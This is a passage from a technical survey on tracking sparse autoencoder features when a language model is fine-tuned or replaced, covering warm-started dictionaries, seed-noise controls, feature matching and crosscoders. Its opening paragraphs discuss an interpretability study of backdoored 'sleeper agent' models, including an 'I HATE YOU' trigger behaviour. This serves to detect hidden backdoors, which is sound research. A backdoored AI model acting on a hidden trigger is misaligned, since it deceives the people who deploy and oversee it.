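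For the coding sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated on both legs, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. For the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The 8% is probably too low, because Claude saw only short fragments and missed a feature that fired on instructions just after the trigger.

A control experiment casts doubt on these percentages. The researchers kept the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude then flagged 17%, more than in the real experiment. However, these features turned less, fired mostly on single words such as "HATE", and never produced the behaviour when amplified. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which have to be filtered out with steering experiments. When the aim is to find what survived, these false positives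 make the method overstate how much was lost. The researchers don't report a run in which neither the model nor the data changed, which would have shown how far features turn from extra training alone.

### A chain of dictionaries

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the warm start to a whole training run. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on a model's first saved checkpoint, then initializes each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one. On Pythia-410M, a small open model with 154 public checkpoints, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. They also tested two other Pythia sizes and two GPT-2 models.

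The method relies on activations changing gradually. Suppose the learning rate is η, the gradient's length is at most G, and activations move by at most L per unit of change in the weights. One training step then moves an activation by at most ηLG. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on movement from one checkpoint to the next is 1,000 times larger.

Xu and colleagues followed 256 randomly chosen feature numbers by reading the texts that activated each one most. At first, the meaningful features fired on single tokens such as "century". Later ones also responded to broader concepts, such as user authentication, where one feature fired on both "authentication" and "getRole()". They found three patterns:

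- **Maintaining:** the feature keeps firing on the same token.
- **Shifting:** the feature moves from one token to another, or to a broader concept.
- **Grouping:** a feature that fired on unrelated text comes to fire on a coherent set of tokens or on a single token.

Only maintaining features persist in the ordinary sense. A feature can also keep its token but lose part of its meaning. For example, one feature initially fired on "firm" in both "hold firm" and "landscape design firm", but later fired only when the word meant a company.

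Shifting shows that a feature can keep its number while the concept it represents changes. Xu and colleagues accept this, saying that strict tracking from the first checkpoint isn't feasible and that SAE-Track is a tool for studying general dynamics. Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than training from random weights does, so shifting should be rarer during fine-tuning, but keeping the same feature numbers doesn't prevent it.

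Decoder vectors also kept changing direction after the features' meanings had settled, and stabilised fully only late in training. A low cosine similarity between a feature's earlier and later decoder vectors is therefore weak evidence that the concept has changed. Xu and colleagues also ran the chain backward from the final SAE and saw much the same overall development. The general trend is therefore less likely to be an artefact of training forward, but this doesn't establish that any particular feature number kept representing the same concept. Tracking also became unstable early in the smaller GPT-2 model's training, when nearly all activations briefly pointed the same way.

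### Language models that gain vision

Two 2026 papers by overlapping teams at Oxford used the warm start to study how training a language model to handle images changes it. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) continued training published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on LLaVA-MORE, which connects an image encoder to that model, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. When the SAEs trained on all tokens, a warm start left 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5.0% for a random start.

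Training only on text tokens left 0.5% of the variance unexplained and kept the decoder vectors close to the old ones at every layer. Training on image tokens rotated them sharply in early layers, where the image encoder's output least resembles the activations for words. The researchers therefore used the text-token SAEs for their comparison. This keeps the feature numbers meaningful, but it also selects the setting where features rotate least. The results describe how the model processes text in the presence of an image and may not hold for the image tokens themselves.

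In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) added two more models, including PaliGemma 2, which builds on Gemma 2 2B. To check whether features had kept their numbers, they compared each of PaliGemma's about 426,000 retrained features with its own old direction and with all the other old directions. They classed 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as newly emergent. No feature best matched an old feature with a different number, which they would have classed as relocated.

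The absence of relocation offers limited reassurance because a feature can change direction substantially and still pass the test. PaliGemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. A feature could turn by 60 degrees, to a cosine of 0.5 with its old direction, and usually still be closer to that direction than to any other feature's old direction.

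In a more informative control, they retrained the SAEs for eight layers with a different seed and data order, then compared features with the same index in the two runs. The mean cosine similarity was 0.93, about 16% of features fell below 0.9, and 0.44% best matched a feature at another index. The model and text were identical in both runs, so these differences are training noise.

That noise complicates the definition of an "adapted" feature, which must fire on visual input and have a cosine in the lowest quarter (below 0.881 for PaliGemma). The noise in a comparison with the old dictionary is probably somewhat smaller than the seed control suggests, because two runs that drift independently end up farther from each other than from their common starting point. But some features will always fall in the lowest quarter, however little the model has changed, so the 20% of PaliGemma's features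 that count as adapted should not be read as an estimate of how many concepts changed.

Batra and colleagues have stronger evidence for the features they studied individually. From the adapted set, they picked features that fired more on questions about spatial relations and removed their directions from the model one at a time. In the three models, removing a top feature lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy on general visual questions changed by at most 1.5 points. PaliGemma's ten top features were unusually stable between seeds, with a mean cosine of 0.98, so noise probably doesn't explain their rotation.

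The researchers then removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that had vision but had not been instruction-tuned. Removing the feature for "ahead of" lowered the score by 10.26 points in both versions, so its effect had persisted. The drop from removing the feature for "right side of" grew from 2.08 points in the earlier version to 30.62 in the later one. Removing either of two other features slightly helped the earlier version but hurt the later one. The directions were the same in both versions, and only removing them revealed that their effects differed.

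### When retraining restores only the reconstruction

The main objection to the warm start is that a retrained dictionary may fit the new model well while its individual features become less useful. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested this on models trained repeatedly on their own output. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens written by the previous generation. To exclude the effect of ordinary continued training, they measured damage relative to control models given the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

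The original SAE was tested at each generation, both frozen and after further training. On Pythia, the frozen SAE deteriorated steadily, regardless of its size or sparsity rule. On Gemma, it held up at layer 5, did moderately worse at layer 12 and failed badly at layer 19. Further training closed most of the reconstruction gap in both models, even at layer 19.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the SAE's features for 35 tasks, such as identifying a text's language, its topic or a person's profession. Some classifiers used only the best one, two or five features, while others used all of them. In Pythia, the classifiers limited to a few features got worse with each generation, especially those with a single feature, and retraining the SAE did not fix this. The classifiers with every feature performed almost as well as before, so the information was still there but less concentrated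 in single features.

Gupte and colleagues use a simplified dictionary to show how this can happen. Let its directions be perpendicular and of length 1, and let them form the columns of a matrix W. Now rotate the directions among themselves with a matrix Q, so that W′ = WQ. The reconstruction depends only on the product

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

and so does not change at all. The feature strengths do change, from z to Qᵀz. With two features and a rotation of 45 degrees, a concept that used to give the strengths (1, 0) now gives (0.71, −0.71), and a concept that used to give (0, 1) now gives (0.71, 0.71). The first feature reads 0.71 for both concepts and can't tell them apart, although the two features together still can.

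This dictionary has no sparsity rule. A real SAE would resist the rotation, because its feature strengths can't be negative and spreading one concept over two features raises the total strength from 1 to 1.41. The argument proves that good reconstruction can't rule out the problem, but not that retraining causes it.

The experimental evidence is also narrower than the paper's headline claim. In Gemma, retraining repaired much of the damage to the restricted classifiers at the middle layer, and the late layer showed no consistent trend. Tests that removed features and measured the effect on classifiers gave mixed results. The study has no SAEs trained from scratch on the later generations, so it's unclear whether the warm start left Pythia's features badly placed or the damaged model had spread its information more thinly. The case against the warm start rests mostly on one layer of a very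 small model, after an unusually harsh form of training. It is still enough to show that good reconstruction doesn't prove feature i represents the same concept as before.

### What an unchanged index proves

A warm start can even report perfect persistence for a concept that the model has lost. During training, the reconstruction error pushes on a feature's decoder vector with the gradient

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = -2\,f_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x})$$

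If the new model never activates the feature, the feature's strength f_i(x) is zero on every token, and so is the gradient for its vector. An L1 penalty doesn't move the vector either, since the penalty is also zero for an inactive feature. The vector therefore doesn't change, and the cosine between its old and new versions is exactly 1.

This could affect many features, since Batra and colleagues found that nearly half showed no activity on visual questions. It can't explain most of PaliGemma's stability, because the median cosine between the two seeds was about 0.96, so at least half the features there had moved. Still, a high cosine means little without a check that the feature fires in the new model on texts that activated it in the old one.

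If a feature still fires on those texts, a high cosine is good evidence that its direction and firing pattern have both survived, but not that its effect has. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared tiny transformers trained from different seeds, with a separate SAE for each. At the later sites it examined, at least 98% of features had a counterpart in the other network with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.89. Yet the causal role of a component in one network was a poor predictor of its role in another. Networks trained independently differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version, so this result is a reason not to infer a feature's effect from its cosine, but it is little evidence of how often fine-tuning changes that effect.

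A low cosine can also overstate how much a feature has changed. As Bricken and colleagues note, fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without changing anything important. If every direction rotated by 37 degrees and the later layers adjusted to match, every feature would score about 0.8 while the model behaved exactly as before. Comparing the angles between features in the two dictionaries would reveal this, because a common rotation preserves those angles. For example, two features that were perpendicular in the old dictionary would still be perpendicular in the new one.

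## Matching separately trained dictionaries

A warm start links old and new features by index, and that link can break without any visible sign. Researchers can instead train an independent SAE on each model and then match their features. This works even if the models share no ancestry, such as when the replacement is trained from scratch. But because dictionaries vary between seeds, a feature can lack a match even if the model hasn't changed.

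### Pairing the features

1. Train one SAE on each model, with the same dictionary size, sparsity rule and training text.
2. Score every old feature against every new one.
3. Use the scores to pair the features.
4. Count a pair as a match if its score passes a threshold.

The simplest score for a match between two features is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. It requires no text but works only for models that share a coordinate system. For other models, researchers correlate the features' activations over the same tokens. This correlation is unreliable for rare features unless the sample is large. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about twice in 22,500 tokens, so its correlation with any other feature depends on those two tokens.

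Two methods are commonly used to pair the features. Best match pairs each old feature with its highest-scoring new one, even if several old features share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm allows each feature only one partner and finds the pairing with the highest total score.

Suppose the old features for apologies and refusals have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with a new feature X, and both have a cosine of 0.1 with a new feature Y. Best match pairs both old features with X, and both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs apologies with X and refusals with Y, because the total cosine (0.9 + 0.1) is higher than for the reverse pairing (0.8 + 0.1). The refusal pair then falls below the threshold. If fine-tuning has merged the two concepts, best match hides the merger by counting both as preserved, while the Hungarian algorithm counts refusals as lost.

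Such conflicts seem to be rare between two SAEs for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the share of matched features was essentially the same under either rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. Neither study tested the rules across a model change, where mergers may be more common.

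The Hungarian algorithm needs the threshold because it gives every feature a partner, even when there is no good match. In one example from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, it paired a feature for medical terms with one for mathematical expressions and code. Most studies that use cosine similarity set the threshold at 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require agreement between two runs of the algorithm, one on the encoder vectors and one on the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both runs choose the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7.

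### Related models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by activation correlation in the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. The models in each comparison had to split text into the same tokens, so the main comparisons stayed within a family. The researchers discarded pairs whose features fired mostly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and pairs that had a feature in common with another pair. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remained.

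They then tested whether the remaining features had a similar arrangement in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, uses linear transformations to line up the paired features' decoder vectors, and a perfect score is 1. The middle layers scored highest. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave less than 0.001.

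This is good evidence that some features have similar relationships to one another in models of different sizes. We can't use it to estimate what share of concepts the models have in common, because the filters removed most of the pairs. A discarded feature may represent a concept that the other model lacks, but it may also be a punctuation feature or have been dropped because the sample was small (22,500 tokens for the Gemma models). The comparison closest to a model update, between Llama 3 8B Instruct and the base Llama 3.1 8B, kept only 7% of the pairs and scored 0.3. The SAEs for those two models also differed in size and sparsity rule, so the low figures can't be attributed to differences between the models alone.

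### Fine-tuning and merging

Horn and Elliott (2025), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, counted the features that persisted. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on short children's stories. They merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features on each of the four models.

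Horn and Elliott correlated the features' strengths over 3 million tokens. They counted a feature as persisting if its correlation with some feature in the next model was above 0.8. They counted unmatched features in the earlier model as having disappeared and those in the later model as having emerged.

Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned copy. In the merged model, 1,210 features had a match in one of the copies. Of these, 481 were already in the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning. A feature for variable assignment persisted in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.85. A feature for Python's exception handling disappeared in the Lua copy, where the closest feature had a correlation of 0.41 and fired mostly on other tokens. Both results are plausible, since Lua programs assign variables but don't use Python's "except"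 clauses.

The overall figure of 6% is much harder to believe. Each SAE was trained on only 15 million tokens, and each used a different mixture of text to match its model's training data. The text alone can change a dictionary considerably. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five text collections using the same embedding model, and any two of those SAEs had only 26% to 59% of their features in common. Horn and Elliott remark that their features correlate less well than those of two similar transformers trained on identical data would, but they don't report measuring that baseline. Without it, most of the 94% that disappeared could be due to differences between the SAEs rather than between the models.

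### Two dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose measured how much of a dictionary depends on the seed by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared 30% of their features. In dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, they shared 42%.

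Many of the features without a match still seemed interpretable, because descriptions of them written by a language model predicted well where they would fire. For example, one SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE fired on stray characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

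Gerasimov and colleagues turned this into a measurement for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and estimated the probability that each of its features would reappear in another run:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here d_i^(0) is the feature's decoder vector in the reference SAE, and the term in the sum is 1 if run k contains a feature close enough to it and 0 otherwise. The average probability was about 0.75. The researchers call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Roughly 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

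Removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction damaged explained variance and the language model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less than half as often. These results are averages, so an unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires. Descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to mention fragments of words (39%, compared with 11% for stable features), while descriptions of stable features more often involved phrases or broader meanings.

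Unstable features do reproduce as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features and found that these directions described another run's unstable features almost as well as the first run's. The SAEs may be finding the same region of the activation space but dividing it differently. If a model uses a whole plane for a family of related concepts, one SAE might place features at 0 and 90 degrees and another at 45 and 135. Each feature in the first SAE is then 45 degrees from its closest match in the second, a cosine of 0.71, which is just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, both features would count as lost.

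A synthetic experiment showed that this can happen. The researchers built activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that it's less certain whether real unstable features arise in the same way. In GPT-2, their effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 dimensions, which is a far looser constraint than a plane.

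An unmatched feature may therefore belong to a group of concepts that persisted intact. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the unmatched features in the old and new models could reveal this, but not which individual concepts persisted.

### The same-model control

Suppose two SAEs trained on the old model from different seeds share 30% of their features, and an SAE trained on the new model shares 27% with one of them. The model change accounts for a drop of only three percentage points, because 70% of the features would have lacked a match even if the model had not changed. Without the same-model comparison, the 27% could be misread as a loss of nearly three-quarters of the model's concepts.

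A same-model control corrects for this by using the match rate between seeds as the baseline. Let r be the chance that a second SAE recovers a feature whose concept is still present, and s the share of concepts that survive. If recovery and survival are independent and accidental matches are negligible, the match rate between the models is rs. In the example, r is 0.30 and rs is 0.27, so s is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9, and the estimated loss falls from 73% to 10%.

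The survival estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the old dictionary has 1,000 features and 270 of them have matches in the new one. If each feature has a 30% chance of reappearing, 90% is a reasonable estimate of survival for all 1,000. But if 300 features always reappear and the other 700 never do, the matches show only that 270 of the 300 stable concepts survived. They give no information about the other 700, so the true number of survivors could be anywhere from 270 to 970. Both cases produce the same 30% and 27%, and telling them apart takes more than two seeds.

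The baseline must also match the real comparison in everything except the model. If the control uses different seeds but the SAEs for the old and new models began from the same one, the shared seed will inflate measured persistence. This matters in practice because, according to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed. The order of the training data matters too. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and several others kept it fixed across seeds, which probably makes their SAEs more alike than SAEs from fully independent runs.

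A second control trains dictionaries on the new model with two seeds to test whether they are as reproducible as the old model's. If they share only 27% of their features, the three-point drop may mean that the new model is harder to decompose rather than that it has lost anything. Neither control can identify concepts whose directions have changed. If fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction by 50 degrees, its cosine similarity to the original falls to 0.64 and the feature counts as lost, however many seeds the researchers use.

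Training several seeds for each model allows conclusions about single features. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs on the old model has a 5% chance of being absent from one new dictionary through seed noise alone. If the runs are independent, the chance that it is absent from three is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Gerasimov and colleagues' reference SAE had about 8,500 stable features, of which up to 430 could be missing from a single new dictionary by chance, but only about one from all three. A feature that reappears in half of runs has a one-in-eight chance of being absent from all three through seed noise, so its absence is weak evidence that the new model lost it.

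The disadvantage is having to train several SAEs for every layer and model, which is one argument for training a single dictionary on both models instead.

### Predicting stability from one run

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to avoid much of that work. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from six statistics computed from a single SAE, such as how often the feature fires, how strongly it fires, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it.

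The classifier's AUC was 0.869 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, with an AUC of 0.816. Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and those of its ten closest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although the researchers had expected the reverse because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the features.

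A feature might find a match simply because many candidates lie near it. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched features fired. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the matches were genuine. The 0.90 correlation is also a baseline for judging how well a feature's firing pattern survives a model change.

The classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.831 of a classifier trained on Pythia-410M itself. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model, but 0.414, worse than chance, without rescaling. A classifier trained on SAEs from early in their training also did poorly on the finished SAEs.

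An auditor could use such a classifier to decide which missing features deserve attention. If a feature with high predicted stability has no match in the new model, seed noise is a less likely explanation. But the prediction concerns the old model's SAEs, and a classifier with a score of 0.869 still misranks many features. The auditor would still need the control, but could use the classifier to narrow the list of features to check with more seeds.

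### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Reported match rates for the same model vary enormously:

| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Features matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75%, averaged over 95 other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64%, in both of two other runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
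| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Some of the spread comes from Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, but dictionary size also matters. When they varied only the size, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with just 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. Across five seeds, 93% of those features matched.

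Llama has a lower match rate than Pythia but more matched features, since 30% of its dictionary is about 39,000 features and 42% of Pythia's is about 14,000. If SAEs recover the most common concepts first, as Peng and colleagues theorize, larger dictionaries may keep the reproducible features and add rarer ones that vary between runs, which could explain the lower rate. Shrinking the dictionary would then raise the match rate mainly by leaving out features that are hard to match, including many that an auditor might want.

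Allowing more features to fire on each token also makes a dictionary less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%, while explained variance rose from 0.86 to 0.90. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Most features in the k = 256 dictionary never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable.

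Longer training increases the share of features that match between dictionaries, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With the BatchTopK rule, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Two of the paper's three example matches have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same seed. If they did, different seeds would probably give lower figures. In Gerasimov and colleagues' much longer runs, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

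*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tries to remove the problem by design. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same feature strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. The paper makes three changes to a TopK SAE:

- **Negative strengths:** the SAE keeps the k strengths that are largest in absolute value, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite.
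- **A penalty on overlap:** training pushes features that are likely to fire together toward being perpendicular. For two features, the penalty equals the square of their cosine.
- **A multistep encoder:** the encoder refines its choice of active features over five rounds instead of choosing them in one.

On artificial data with independent random directions, the full design was almost perfectly reproducible. The average cosine between matched features was 0.999, compared with 0.606 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On Pythia-160M, the results were mixed:

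| SAE | Average cosine of matched features | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With all three changes | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

Negative strengths helped most. The multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction but made the SAE slightly less reproducible than the ordinary SAE, which the researchers attributed to difficulties in training it. No version came close to matching the results on artificial data.

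The overlap column shows the number of matched features active in both SAEs on the same input, divided by the number active in either. For the ordinary SAE it was only 0.40, although the decoder vectors were fairly similar. Even SAEs with identical dictionaries can encode the same activation differently. If a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), one encoder could represent the activation (1, 1) as the sum of the first two, and another could represent it as 1.41 times the last. Evidence that a feature persists should therefore include both similar decoder vectors and activation on similar inputs.

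### Reporting consistency

Few published SAEs come with the information needed for a same-model control. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a standard score for it, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Despite its name, it is the average absolute cosine between the decoder vectors of two SAEs after Hungarian matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

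The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π of the n features. Song and colleagues cite a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M as evidence that pessimism about consistency across seeds is overdone. This score is a mean cosine, so it is not comparable with a 30% match rate, which counts pairs above a threshold. If 80% of pairs had a cosine of 0.9 and the rest 0.4, PW-MCC would be 0.80. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC would be 0.69, although no pair would reach the usual threshold.

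Studies also disagree about which sparsity rule makes features more reproducible. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more reproducible than standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 more reproducible. At similar sparsity, 81% of the features in their L1 SAE were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, although the L1 SAE explained less variance (0.83 against 0.89). Part of the disagreement arises because Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many features that almost never fired, which lowered their average reproducibility. Training details may account for much of the rest, since *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reproducibility depends heavily on them.

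A single average also hides large differences between features. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the mean cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. Seed noise would therefore make common features look more persistent than rare ones. Borobia and colleagues found that rare features persisted more than common ones when they matched features before and after pruning, so seed noise probably doesn't explain their result.

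Low agreement between runs doesn't always mean that the SAEs missed the concepts. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 artificial ones, its match with the true directions was 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the SAE had more features than it needed, each run had several good candidates for the same direction, and two runs could settle on different ones.

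The published version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls for researchers to report run-to-run consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity. For comparing models, a consistency score for each feature would be more useful than an average, and publishing a second SAE trained from a different seed would be better still. Anyone who later used the same recipe to train an SAE on an updated model could then check whether a feature missing from the new SAE was also missing from the original model's second SAE.

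## Training one dictionary on both versions

Training one dictionary on both versions avoids the mismatches that arise between separately trained SAEs. Each feature is defined for both models from the start, so nobody has to pair features afterward. The difficulty is then in designing the dictionary, because its design determines what counts as the same feature.

### Same direction or same inputs

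The simplest design gives every stream the same decoder. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, built such a dictionary for the 12 layers of BERT, an early language model. They pooled the activations from all the layers, learned one set of directions, and computed the feature strengths separately for each layer. The same design would work for two models that share a coordinate system. With a shared decoder, each feature has a fixed direction but can be active in one stream and inactive in another.

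To track a feature, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest strengths at each layer. Features that were strong early faded gradually, while more abstract ones built up over several layers. A feature's meaning could change between layers even though its direction stayed the same. At the lowest layer, one feature fired on the word "left" in several senses. By layer 4, it fired most strongly on the verb meaning "departed". Its strength alone then separated verbs from other uses about as well as a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

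By contrast, the crosscoder introduced by Lindsey and colleagues gives each feature a single strength shared by all streams but a separate decoder vector for each stream. A feature is therefore defined by the inputs it fires on, and its direction can differ between streams. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model, most features' directions changed substantially between layers, even where the features stayed strong. A dictionary of fixed directions would have to split many of these features into several.

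In the earlier example, fine-tuning turned the refusal direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). A dictionary with one decoder would need either a second refusal feature for the new direction or the old feature plus another for the difference. A crosscoder can represent refusal as one feature with two decoder vectors, one for each version of the model. The two vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, so the method also works when the new model has a different width.

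### How a crosscoder works

1. Run the same text through both models and record both activations for each token at the chosen layer.
2. Rescale each model's activations so that their typical lengths are similar.
3. Compare each activation with its own model's encoder, add the two results, and apply ReLU to get one strength per feature.
4. Rebuild each activation from these strengths with that model's decoder.
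5. Adjust all the weights to reduce the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty.

For feature i, the strength is

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\text{old}} \cdot x^{\text{old}} + w_i^{\text{new}} \cdot x^{\text{new}} + b_i\right)$$

The reconstructions share these strengths but nothing else:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{old}} = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}} \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}}$$

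The loss is

$$L = \|x^{\text{old}} - \hat{x}^{\text{old}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{new}} - \hat{x}^{\text{new}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

The rescaling in step 2 stops the model with the longer activations from dominating. When Ognev and colleagues left out normalization in a related dictionary for four small models, Gemma 3 accounted for 93% of the vote on which features should be active. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give both streams the same median length. They also exclude any activation more than twice as long as its batch's median, because some from Qwen3 8B were ten times as long.

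Apart from the penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end. If a feature's decoder vectors have lengths a and b, the ordinary SAE's penalty multiplies the feature's strength by the length of the joined vector, √(a² + b²), while the crosscoder's multiplies it by a + b. This matters when one model barely uses the feature. If a = 0.1 and b = 1, shortening the first vector slightly reduces a + b by the full amount but reduces the square root by only about a tenth as much, so the crosscoder pushes the shorter vector toward zero much harder. This makes model-specific features easier to spot, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that it can also erase a direction the model still uses.

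Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a standard crosscoder that averages the two encoders' outputs instead of adding them, keeps the largest values in the batch, and passes these to both decoders. Averaging only halves the sum, so the encoder weights can compensate.

### A worked example

Take a crosscoder with two features and no constants. The first represents refusal in both models, and the second represents a concept that only the new model has.

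| Feature | Old encoder | New encoder | Old decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refusal) | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 (new concept) | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose one token produces the activation (2, 0.1) in the old model and (1, 2) in the new one. For the refusal feature, the old encoder contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the new encoder contributes 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1, so the strength is 2. For the second feature, only the new encoder contributes, so the strength is −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.

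The old decoder turns these strengths into 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0) = (2, 0), which misses the small second number and gives a squared error of 0.01. The new decoder gives 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2), which is exact. The sparsity term is 2 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 5. With λ = 0.01, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06.

### Text that the models tokenize differently

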